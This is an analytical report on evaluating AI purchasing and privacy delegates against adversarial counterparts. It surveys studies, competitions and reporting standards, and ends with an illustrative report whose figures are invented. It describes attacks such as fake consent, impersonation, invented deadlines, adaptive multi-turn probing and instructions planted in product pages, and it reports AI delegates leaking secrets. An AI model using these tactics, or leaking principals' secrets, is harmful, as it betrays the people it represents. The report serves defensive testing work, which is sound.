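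Each of Zhang and Yang's simulations has three agents. The first sends private information about itself to the second, which acts as the delegate. The third tries to get that information from the delegate by email or another messaging service. In one scenario, the head of a publishing house wants an editor to reveal what the editor's partner has said about troubles in their relationship. The researchers switch off the first agent once it has sent its data, so it can never consent to sharing the information, and passing it on is always wrong.

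Zhang and Yang selected five scenarios in which direct requests rarely worked, and ran all three agents on GPT-4.1-mini. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched separately in each scenario for better attacker instructions. It wrote 30 versions and tried each once. The program re-ran the most successful version ten times to check that its success wasn't luck, and Gemini used the transcripts and scores to rewrite all 30. It usually based each rewrite on that version's own history, but when one version set a new record score, Gemini used it in rewriting all of them. Ten such rounds took 400 simulations per scenario.

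In the defence phase that followed, Gemini rewrote the delegate's instructions over ten steps of 30 simulations. It used a single set of instructions meant to work in all five scenarios. After each phase, the researchers ran every scenario another 20 times. The table gives the average leak velocity, which counts early leaks more heavily than late ones.

| Stage | Strategy | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
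| Start | The attacker asks directly, and the delegate has general instructions to be discreet | 3.4% |
| First attack | The attacker claims to have consent and invents an emergency or deadline | 76.0% |
| First defence | The delegate requires explicit consent from the person concerned | 2.5% |
| Second attack | The attacker poses as that person, gives consent, then asks for the information | 42.2% |
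| Second defence | The delegate follows fixed steps, checking who sent each message and contacting the person if necessary | 7.1% |

A tester who only reran the first attack would have reported 2.5% for a defence, when a new search could raise that score to 42.2%. Zhang and Yang found a similar gap for a comprehensive defence that they had language models write without any search. It scored 1.4% against direct requests, but 46.3% after the program searched for attacks on it.

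The attacks improved unevenly. In the publishing scenario, the best attack's score rose from 7% to 56% in the first three steps of the first search, fell to 31% by the fifth, and reached 96% in the eighth.

### The search that found nothing

Zhang and Yang couldn't find a third attack that raised leakage above 7.1%. This is better evidence for the second defence than a good score against old attacks would be, because the same search method had already broken two other defences.

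How much better depends on what the search could have found. The search did worse when the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1, so a stronger model might do better. When they repeated the search for the second attack, it found impersonation again. This makes the finding more credible, but it also suggests that repeated runs may all miss the same weaknesses. 400 simulations is also a small number compared with the 10,000 practice sessions in the claim proposed for the machine buyer.

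The second defence would also do little to protect the machine buyer's price ceiling. It makes sure that consent is genuine, which helps when the delegate may release a secret to the right person. But a seller's agent can learn the ceiling without posing as anyone else, by haggling and watching the offers.

### New scenarios, other models and a real inbox

To see whether the strategies worked elsewhere, Zhang and Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the attacks for 100 new scenarios. The first attack raised leak velocity from 31.2% to 49.4%, and the first defence cut it to 6.5%. The second attack raised it to 17.6%, or 32.4% when Gemini could also learn from the most successful rewrites. The second defence cut these two figures to 2.9% and 4.9%.

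The attacks behind those last figures came from a search against the first defence, so the figures don't show how the second would fare if an attacker looked for its weaknesses in each new scenario.

Results from one model also may not hold for another. The second attack scored 42.2% when the delegate ran on GPT-4.1-mini with the first defence, but only 6.8% on the larger GPT-4.1. When the researchers ran the search directly against GPT-4.1, it found no successful attacks in its first steps but significant weaknesses by the end. A vendor that tests its delegate only with attacks developed on another model could easily miss such weaknesses.

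Defences transferred less well than attacks. With the second defence, leak velocity under the second attack was zero on GPT-4.1. On Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, it was 19.1%, slightly worse than with the first defence on that model. Zhang and Yang suggest that weaker models can't reliably follow such detailed instructions. A leak rate therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and a vendor that changes the model has to repeat the search.

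The researchers give a 95% interval of 29.4% to 33.1% for the 31.2% starting figure. They calculated it by resampling repeated runs within each of the same 100 scenarios, so it reflects variation between runs but not the effect of choosing different scenarios. An interval that also accounted for new scenarios would probably be wider.

Zhang and Yang also tested impersonation outside the simulation. An agent running on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser managed a live Outlook account, and the attacker tried to obtain someone's mental-health diagnosis. The attack succeeded in three of five trials, even though the messages were clearly spoofed. In the other two, the agent flagged the supposed consent as suspicious. With five trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 15% to 95%. These trials show that the weakness exists in a real product, but they provide almost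 no evidence about how often it would matter.

### Attacks with a script

Gomaa and colleagues tested a wider range of situations with a less flexible attacker. Their benchmark, CONVERSE, includes 611 privacy attacks across travel, property and insurance planning. For each attack, they fixed in advance the fact to extract, the request and a plausible reason for asking. In one, an estate agent's AI asks about a client's retirement plans, supposedly to find homes that suit an active life. The outside agent works the request into an ordinary planning conversation, typically by the second or third turn.

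The table gives their results for travel planning, with 95% intervals for the attacks.

| Assistant's model | Successful privacy attacks | Required parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% ± 3.5 | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% ± 8.0 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% ± 6.4 | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% ± 6.7 | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% ± 6.3 | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% ± 6.4 | 65.3% |
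| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% ± 5.2 | 83.1% |

The paper's headline range of 37% to 88% appears to combine GPT-5's result for travel with Gemini 2.5 Flash's 37.9% across all three domains.

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, and the two models that leaked least completed less of the plan than most of the others. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 and leaked far less, so an assistant can be useful without leaking at GPT-5's rate.

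Attack success also depended on the kind of secret. In property and insurance planning, Claude Sonnet 4 gave away too much detail in 91% to 94% of attacks on facts it should have shared only in general terms. Attacks on facts unrelated to the task succeeded 58% to 72% of the time.

High success rates in this test are much more informative than low ones. The outside agent can respond to what the assistant says, but it doesn't search for a better pretext when one fails or learn from the previous conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 27.6% rate is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined counterpart could achieve. Gomaa and colleagues suggest using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to find other weaknesses.

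### An attacker that plans as it talks

Das and colleagues let the attacker change its plan during the conversation. One part of the attacker reviews the dialogue and chooses the next tactic, and another writes the message. One version of the attacker works through a list of three to six intermediate goals, while the other picks only its next move. The attacker knows the public facts of the situation, but not the delegate's private instructions or the records the delegate holds. The attacker gets one conversation of up to 100 turns.

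In the insurance scenario, a hospital's agent had to verify a claim without revealing the patient's family medical history. In the other scenario, a candidate's agent had to arrange a job interview without revealing the candidate's other appointments. The delegate ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, and every fact in its records was labeled as shareable or not. Das and colleagues tested 20 people in each scenario and compared their attackers with two older attackers.

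| Secret | Older attack, separate questions | Older attack, conversation | New attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% and 75% |
| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% and 45% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% and 55% |

A tester using only the older attacks would have found no leaks in the scheduling scenario. With 20 people, that result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 14%, and the new attackers succeeded well above that rate. The exact rates remain uncertain, since 15 successes out of 20 gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 91%.

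The model behind the attacker again made a large difference. Against the same delegate, the attacker with intermediate goals obtained the medical history from 55% of patients' records when it ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 90% when it ran on one with 70 billion.

Most successful attacks finished within 10 to 20 turns, so a limit of 40 messages would have prevented few of them. Honest counterparts needed only two to five turns, so a much tighter limit would have had little effect on them. However, haggling over a machine could take longer than arranging an interview, and an attacker that knew about the limit could plan for it.

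Das and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could infer a patient's mental-health condition when the delegate did not state it. The attacker guessed correctly for 70% of patients. But it misread general remarks about depression or anxiety and assigned a condition to every patient who had none, so a real attacker would not know which guesses to trust.

These delegates leaked nothing to honest counterparts. A control of this kind is worth running because it shows that the attack caused the leaks. By contrast, the 15 agents that Goel and Gurevych tested without an attacker leaked in an average of 67.9% of their deliberately difficult scenarios. If a delegate leaks that often to honest counterparts, a high leak rate under attack is weak evidence that the attack worked.

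Still, the attacker in the study by Das and colleagues adapts to the delegate's replies but starts each conversation afresh. Unlike Zhang and Yang's attacker, it can't practise on a copy of the delegate beforehand to find the questions that work best.

### Tests of price limits and deadlines

The secrets in these studies are mostly personal facts that a delegate could withhold completely, but a delegate negotiating a price has to act on its limit. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how well 17 open-weight models protect such limits. The agents negotiated refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales in 205 situations, each with seven versions of the counterpart. One version cooperated, and the others used tactics such as very low offers, false deadlines, direct questions about the limit, or instructions hidden in a message.

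A fixed program sets the counterpart's prices. If the agent states its limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and won't move, so Liu can calculate what the disclosure costs. A simple rule-based agent that revealed nothing obtained, on average, 70% of the gain that a faithful agent could have achieved. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the gain fell to zero. If the lowest price the machine buyer could get were 46,000 euros, obtaining 70% of the possible gain would mean paying 48,700. Stating the limit would raise the price to 55,000, costing the firm 6,300.

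The complete loss follows from the program's design, and real sellers may do less damage. Liu notes that language models playing the other side often fail to exploit a limit even when they know it. The loss is best read as the harm a skilled seller could cause.

The models disclosed the price limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Of all agreements, 48% involved at least one breach, such as revealing a secret, accepting terms worse than the limit, or skipping a required approval. Liu tested different instructions and a software guard on one model, and neither improved results substantially. The rule-based agent succeeded without a breach in 92% of the test scenarios, so the task is feasible.

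The 2% offers limited reassurance. Liu counts a limit as disclosed only if the figure appears in the same sentence as words about a limit, as in "the lowest we can accept is $425". A remark about "the mid-fifties" wouldn't count, nor would a series of offers that levels off just below the ceiling. The counterpart also uses the same tactics against every agent instead of looking for each one's weaknesses.

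Huang and colleagues tested subtler disclosures, but only in single replies. Their bargaining cases include buying a car, renting a home and negotiating a salary, with secrets such as the highest acceptable price, an urgent deadline or the lack of an alternative. They used an opponent model to try to reconstruct the secrets from each reply. The figures below use the severity-weighted leakage score described earlier and combine bargaining cases with disputes and applications.

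| Model | Leakage | Task utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.1% → 62.8% |
| Marin 8B, before and after training | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.5% → 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 57.7% → 19.0% | 52.5% → 59.5% |

Training made the small models both more discreet and more useful. When they still leaked, it was often because they answered a legitimate question and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. For example, the machine buyer's agent could confirm a delivery date and then explain that the old machine leaves the workshop at the end of the month.

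The improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar cases, because the training and test sets cover the same types of scenario. On the separate test by Li and Shi, the trained Qwen3-4B leaked in 11 of 108 cases, down from 13 before training. Most of its improvement on that test came from fewer unnecessary refusals.

Huang and colleagues use an opponent that doesn't learn in what they call adversarial training. When a different model replaced that opponent for the test, the trained Llama model's leakage rose only from 3.7% to 6.0% in one training run, which is encouraging. However, neither opponent tried to find replies that this particular agent handles badly, and each had only one message.

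Their data also suggest that the reported leakage is an underestimate. The opponent reads each reply four times, at different levels of randomness, and the researchers average the four scores. A seller who can reread a message would instead combine the readings. In a separate analysis, each reading missed secrets that another recovered, and combining all four recovered 26% to 39% more secrets than any single reading.

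Neither study measures what the pattern of offers reveals over a whole negotiation. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* does, but it does not test counterparts that actively probe for a limit, which it leaves to future research. So none of the three studies shows how closely a seller's agent could estimate the machine buyer's ceiling if it practised first and chose its offers to learn as much as possible.

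A tester could build such a test from existing methods by applying Zhang and Yang's search to haggling, hiding a different ceiling in each practice negotiation and scoring the attacker's final estimate. Running 400 practice negotiations in each of 200 scenarios would cost 8,000 euros at the ten cents a session assumed earlier. A vendor of commercial delegates could afford that.

### How the tests compare

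Most of these experiments use simplified agents. Chen and colleagues came closer to real products by testing 13 combinations of agent software and language model, with working files, tools and memory. Some of their scenarios change who belongs to a group, or what a member may see, before the attack begins. In one recurring failure, agents kept honouring permissions that no longer applied. A machine buyer could make the same mistake with a former purchasing adviser who now works for the seller. But the 208 attacks are fixed, so the study doesn't test how these agents respond to an attacker who adapts.

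The table covers the six studies with an active counterpart. The first three columns show whether each study states the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. "Whole agent" means the attacker faces an agent with memory and tools, even if the tools are simulated. "Unknown" doesn't mean "no". "Promised" means the paper announces a release.

| Study | Knowledge | Access | Budget | Adapts to the defence | Whole agent | Usefulness | Uncertainty | Materials |
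|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Yang | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small talk only | Some results | Released |
| Gomaa and colleagues | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Promised |
| Das and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within one conversation | Memory, no tools | Yes | Unknown | Released |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, single replies | Yes | Trained models only | Promised |
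| Liu | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Limited set of actions | Yes | Yes | Promised |
| Chen and colleagues | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Code released |

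## What should be released so that outsiders can attack the defence?

Three of the six studies with an active counterpart promised to release their materials but had not done so when their papers came out. Until the materials appear, anyone who wants to test whether a better attack would raise the leak rates has to rebuild the delegates first.

People who build a defence are badly placed to find its flaws. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". They write that after a lot of work on a defence, it is easy to believe it works when the standard attacks fail. Almost all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues weakened in 2020 had already withstood an adaptive attack by their own authors.

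Few outsiders re-test published defences, partly because it takes so long. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. At that ratio, releasing working code would let the same people test six defences in the time they now need for one. Rebuilding a defence also lets the defender answer any successful attack by saying that the copy differed from the original.

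Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the source code, the exact model tested, and a one-line script that runs the full defence on any input. They note that developers usually care most about running their own evaluation quickly, but an outsider needs something simple and correct to start from.

### What to release for a delegate

For the machine buyer, the one-line script would be a command that starts the complete delegate with every defence switched on and lets the outsider type as the seller. A delegate also has parts that an image classifier lacks. Baek and colleagues point out that the same model with the same prompt can behave differently if its memory or the replies from its tools change. Their list of things to release includes tool descriptions, permissions, initial memory and records of what the agent did. Applied to the machine buyer, the full package might look like this:

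| Item | What the vendor releases | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text, with gaps for the ceiling and the deadline | Outsiders attack a delegate with guessed instructions |
| Model | Its exact version and settings | Outsiders may test a version that leaks more or less |
| Filters | Code, thresholds and blocked phrases | Nobody can tell why an attack failed |
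| Tool stubs (programs that stand in for real tools) | Imitations of the email account, loan form and product search | Outsiders can't safely test leaks through actions |
| Memory and permissions | What the delegate remembers at the start and may read | Leaks from earlier purchases go untested |
| Synthetic principals | Invented firms with invented secrets, and a program that makes more | Outsiders can test only the cases the vendor chose |
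| Session logs | Every message, tool call and filter decision, including failed attacks | Nobody can recount the leaks |
| Judge | Its model, its instructions and a sample checked by people | Nobody can estimate how many leaks it missed |

The logs are useful even to outsiders who never run an attack. If the vendor's judge searched only for "55,000", an outsider could search the same transcripts for "5,500" in answers about a ten per cent deposit, which would reveal the same figure. Storage is a minor obstacle, since two million practice sessions would take up 80 gigabytes at an assumed 40 kilobytes each.

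The released materials must all describe the same frozen version of the system. A vendor that revises its filters every week can keep the tested version running for outsiders alongside the current one. The language model is harder to freeze if it belongs to another company. Baek and colleagues warn that released code may still depend on proprietary models and changing services, so releasing it doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the result. Once the provider retires the model, outsiders can no longer attack the tested delegate, though they can still read its logs.

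### Why the principals should be invented

The package has to exclude real principals' data, because the vendor is inviting people to extract secrets. Any successful attack on a real firm's records would leak them, and the logs would then publish them. Invented secrets also make more tests possible. For example, an outsider can give copies of the delegate different ceilings and compare their replies, which wouldn't work with real data because a real firm has only one ceiling.

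Invented firms are less realistic, though. If a program draws ceilings at random, a firm's ceiling is unrelated to its accounts, and the test misses leaks that an attacker could find only by combining a reply with public information. The program should therefore generate each firm's ceiling and accounts from the same invented finances. The clutter of a real inbox is harder to imitate, because an old email to the bank may mention a figure that nobody would have thought to include.

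Simulation can also make agents look less secure than they are. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition to attack AI agents. On coding tasks, which the organisers built from real transcripts, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.8% on tasks with simulated tools. They suggest that realism may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways. A vendor could check the effect by privately running the same attacks on consenting firms' records and publishing only the number of leaks.

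### Opening a system without releasing it

A vendor that licenses its model from another company can't publish the model and may refuse to publish its filters, but it can still let outsiders attack the delegate on its own servers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of such hosted access. The system may change during the study, and researchers rarely see the model's internal scores. When a request fails, they often can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter caught it. The machine buyer's vendor could solve most of these problems by hosting a frozen version that reports which part blocked each message and lets the tester set the ceiling.

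Companies can show more to testers they invite, because those testers can sign confidentiality agreements, but the company then chooses its own examiners. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. Invited testers may also have little time. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, some members of OpenAI's network of outside testers work as little as five to ten hours a year, whereas the strong attacker proposed for the machine buyer gets two weeks of an expert's time for each scenario.

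A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a working attack. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports a top reward of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. A vendor of delegates would need to consider what its own flaws are worth to an attacker. A dealer who could extract the ceilings of 50 buyers might gain up to 450,000 euros, so a bounty of 5,000 euros wouldn't persuade that dealer to report the method. It might still attract researchers who don't sell machines.

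An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of security because skilled attackers may not have tried to claim it. The vendor can make this evidence more informative by publishing how many people took part and how many sessions they ran.

### Public competitions

Competitions attract far more attackers and also record failed attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. Participants attacked agents without knowing which model each one used, and new scenarios appeared every week. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts. Gray Swan also ran the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

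| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March to April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| How attackers reached the agent | Conversation or planted text | Planted text only |

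Some of the 2025 scenarios tested secrecy directly. In one, participants had to make a medical clerk's agent reveal one patient's records to another. The agent could look up 100 simulated patients but had instructions never to do this. Across all scenarios about confidential information, attacks succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when participants talked to the agent and in 29.8% when they planted instructions in material that it read. A vendor that tests the machine buyer only in conversation could therefore miss the easier attack, which is to plant instructions in a data sheet or a product page.

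Such averages don't predict leak rates in ordinary use, and they can be low even when many scenarios are vulnerable. In the later competition, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model accumulated at a roughly steady rate until the end of the three weeks, so participants hadn't exhausted the possible attacks, although some of the later successes probably reused earlier ideas.

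Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so their results apply to the models rather than the products. Newer contests come closer to testing complete systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, also run by Gray Swan, for planting instructions that hijack production agents, including the software around the model, and lists several more rounds of the competition during 2026. In October, Gray Swan relaunched its public platform with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

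In a competition to attack the machine buyer, participants would need to haggle as sellers and then estimate its price ceiling. They would adapt to the prize rules, as participants did when Nasr and colleagues paid extra for the shortest successful attack. A prize for the most leaks would encourage people to reuse one trick across many scenarios, while a prize for the first leak in each scenario would give them a reason to work on the difficult ones.

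### Protecting people who test in good faith

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Such terms deter honest testers more than they deter a dishonest seller, who does not plan to publish.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, for example by letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers.

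In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise of this kind. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers who face third-party claims. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. The machine buyer's language model probably belongs to someone other than its vendor, so even if the vendor adopted the promise, the model's owner could close a tester's account for sending hostile messages. The vendor would also need the owner's agreement.

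US law only partly protects outside testers. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, but a HackerOne executive told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, persuading a delegate to reveal a price may not count as security research under the department's definition.

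Testers who use an AI model to play the seller may also find that it refuses to write attacks. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they also don't protect good-faith security research that uses advanced AI models. Disclose.io infers that the bills give AI companies one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, which could include a tester's requests for attacks.

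### Does release arm attackers?

A seller could use the same package to practise attacking the machine buyer. Knowing the design of the MELON defence, for example, made the attack by Nasr and colleagues more successful. If attacks were published too, the seller would not need to practise.

But that attack usually succeeded without this knowledge too. By Kerckhoffs' principle, a vendor should assume that a determined seller will learn the design anyway. Keeping the design secret may shut out honest testers while the seller practises on an imitation.

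This argument is stronger for publishing a defence than for publishing attacks that work. A seller needs time and skill to find a weakness in filter code, but anyone can paste a published attack. Attacks can also work on products whose makers never took part in the test. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. If a vendor fixes its own delegate and then publishes the attack, it may expose its competitors' customers.

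Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on an open model called Qwen and failed on every closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes.

That choice limits the harm, but it also makes the public attacks of little use for testing a strong system. A vendor could run all 95 against a delegate built on one of those closed models, find no leaks and learn almost nothing. Researchers can partly solve this problem by asking for an evaluation on the larger collection of 2,679 attacks. Zou and colleagues likewise planned a private leaderboard for their attacks, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known examples.

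A vendor can also fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to disclose what they find but asks them to coordinate the timing. For the machine buyer, the vendor could publish the design and most of the logs immediately, and hold back the sessions in which attacks succeeded until it has changed the delegate and the testers have attacked it again. An agreed deadline would stop the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely.

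The objection to release is strongest when a fix will take a long time. Some customers may run the delegate on their own computers and update it once a year, or the flaw may lie in a model that only another company can retrain. Publishing a working attack would expose customers for months, and once a seller learns a firm's price ceiling, the firm can't make it secret again. In such cases the vendor has good reason to show the attack only to independent testers who agree to keep it confidential.

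It should still tell its customers that the flaw exists. The firm buying the machine could then give its delegate a ceiling of 50,000 euros and have an employee handle any higher offer. A seller who extracted that ceiling could push the price at most 4,000 euros above its own minimum, instead of almost 9,000, before having to deal with a person.

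## What should the written report contain?

A firm that wants an AI to buy things on its behalf will read a report on the test, but is unlikely to read the vendor's filter code or search its session logs. The report therefore has to state the vendor's promises in terms the firm can understand and include enough detail for a specialist to dispute them. No official standard covers exactly this kind of test, but several cover related tests.

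### What STREAM would add

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report that meets the minimum level of a criterion earns half a point, and one that meets the full-credit level earns a whole point. Five of the criteria matter most for a test of secrecy:

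| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which versions the testers used, whether one matches the deployed version, and which had all safeguards on | An estimate of the difference, if they tested only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try |
| Automated judge | Whether anyone checked it against people or another judge | How often the two agreed, or why nobody checked |
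| Uncertainty | An interval or standard error | The number of test runs as well |
| Other conditions | Results with, say, fewer safeguards, or a statement that nobody tested this | Summary figures, or a reason for not testing |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the safeguards criterion with an invented example. A company lists three active safeguards and reports that its testers spent 240 hours over six weeks developing ways around them, plus another 12 hours on one evaluation because the model kept refusing to answer. These details show how much effort the testers made, but a secrecy report also needs the leak rate at several budgets so that readers can judge whether another 240 hours would have got the testers further.

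Under three of these criteria, a company can also earn full credit by explaining why it skipped a step. This is reasonable when the model answers every question, because the testers have no refusals to bypass. But a secrecy test measures whether an attacker can get past the defences, so a vendor that didn't try to break its own delegate has no result to report, whatever its reason for not trying.

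Two other STREAM rules would carry over well. The first is that testers should state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. The machine buyer's vendor could commit to "at most four leaks" before anyone sees a transcript. The second rule is that all the required information must appear in one document, so a vendor couldn't put the attacker's budget in a separate blog post.

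McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can score well. They also don't consider STREAM sufficient for red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### What official guidance adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then justify why the safeguards are good enough. AISI has also published an example of such a justification in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

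UK AISI's guidance concerns users who misuse a model, whereas a delegate's attacker is usually the counterpart, but its list of safeguards is still useful for testing the machine buyer. It separates safeguards within the system, such as filters, from those that keep attackers away from it and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. The machine buyer's claim allows each seller one live session, so it depends on the vendor recognising a seller who comes back under another name. A test could easily overlook that check, so the report should describe how the testers attacked it as well as the filters.

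NIST's taxonomy gives vendors common names for attacks. NIST (2026) announced that the latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), focuses on AI agents and has a new index of attacks on them. It invited comments on the draft until 18 December. If two vendors cite the same index entry for an attack, a firm can tell they mean the same one. The vendors still have to report how long they tried the attack and how often it worked.

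The case for reporting new attacks separately from old ones comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI). The strongest existing attack on an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in banking, travel and messaging tasks, which they were not designed for.

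CAISI also recommends reporting results for each goal and for repeated attempts. Attacks with five different malicious goals succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The average hid large differences between goals such as sending an innocuous email and more serious ones such as running a malicious program. A report on the machine buyer should likewise separate leaks of the ceiling from leaks of the deadline.

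*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. It also recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. Combined with STREAM, this suggests that a vendor could handle attacks too dangerous to publish by giving them to an independent body and printing that body's confirmation in the report.

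There is less official guidance on adaptive attacks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, leaves red-teaming and tests of agents out of its best-practice document. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers agents, but only on automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests later.

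### What developers report now

McCaslin and colleagues found that the reports developers publish with new models often omit basic details of method. One concern is that some developers give results only for models with safeguards on, which can hide what the model would do after a jailbreak. For a delegate, giving results only with the defences off would be worse, because no customer uses the product that way. Those results are still useful for helping to show that the attack works.

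*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with the STREAM reporting standard, but only for chemical and biological tests. Reporting on attacks against agents still varies widely. In VentureBeat's comparison from spring 2026, only Anthropic reported results for several different numbers of attempts.

Readers can calculate from the published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface that the safeguards cut the attack success rate within 200 attempts by about a quarter. They can't tell from those figures whether the attackers knew how the safeguards worked, so an informed attacker could succeed more often. If the report had given only a single score and no number of attempts, readers couldn't have compared the success rates with and without safeguards.

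Prompt-injection rates are also weak evidence about whether an agent leaks secrets to a counterpart. A seller's agent can learn a buyer's price ceiling by asking about deposits, without planting any instructions, so a buyer's agent could score very well on prompt-injection tests and still reveal the ceiling.

Research papers can be more specific. Shbita and colleagues at IBM turned 808 starting prompts into about 15,000 attacks and named the attacking model, the judge and the 20-turn conversation limit. But they reported benchmark results as attack success, where lower is better, and red-team results as robustness, where higher is better. They pointed out the switch, but a vendor could avoid the confusion by reporting leak rates throughout.

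### A complete report on the machine buyer

The following report fits on about a page. All its figures are invented.

| Entry | Machine buyer, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Against the attacker described here, the delegate reveals its secret in at most 4 of 200 purchase scenarios. It closes a deal with an honest seller in at least 180. The vendor set both limits before the test. |
| Attacker's goal | Estimate the price ceiling to within 1,000 euros (100 scenarios) or the deadline to within a day (100 scenarios) |
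| Definition of a leak | Testers run the final attack ten times, with a different secret each time. The scenario counts as a leak if at least six estimates are close enough. For either secret, 14% of guesses made without a conversation are close enough. |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the delegate except the secret, plus usual machine prices, the firm's accounts and its earlier deals with the seller |
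| Offline access | A full copy of the delegate, with invented secrets and the filters' scores |
| Live access | One session of up to 40 messages, with attachments and a product page. Software ends the session, and the vendor checks company registrations to stop sellers returning. |
| Attack budget | 10,000 practice sessions per scenario |
| Testers' spending | 200,000 euros on practice sessions, 30,000 euros on other computing and 24 weeks of expert time, for the whole test |
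| System version | Version 3.2, identical to the one on sale: dated language model, instructions, two filters, memory of two purchases, email, loan form and product search |
| Attacks tried | 500 old messages, two separate automated searches with different attacking models, and two experts working by hand |
| Leaks by practice sessions per scenario, with 95% intervals | None: 0 of 200 (0–1.8%)<br>100: 1 (0–2.8%)<br>1,000: 2 (0.1–3.6%)<br>5,000: 3 (0.3–4.3%)<br>10,000: 3 (0.3–4.3%) |
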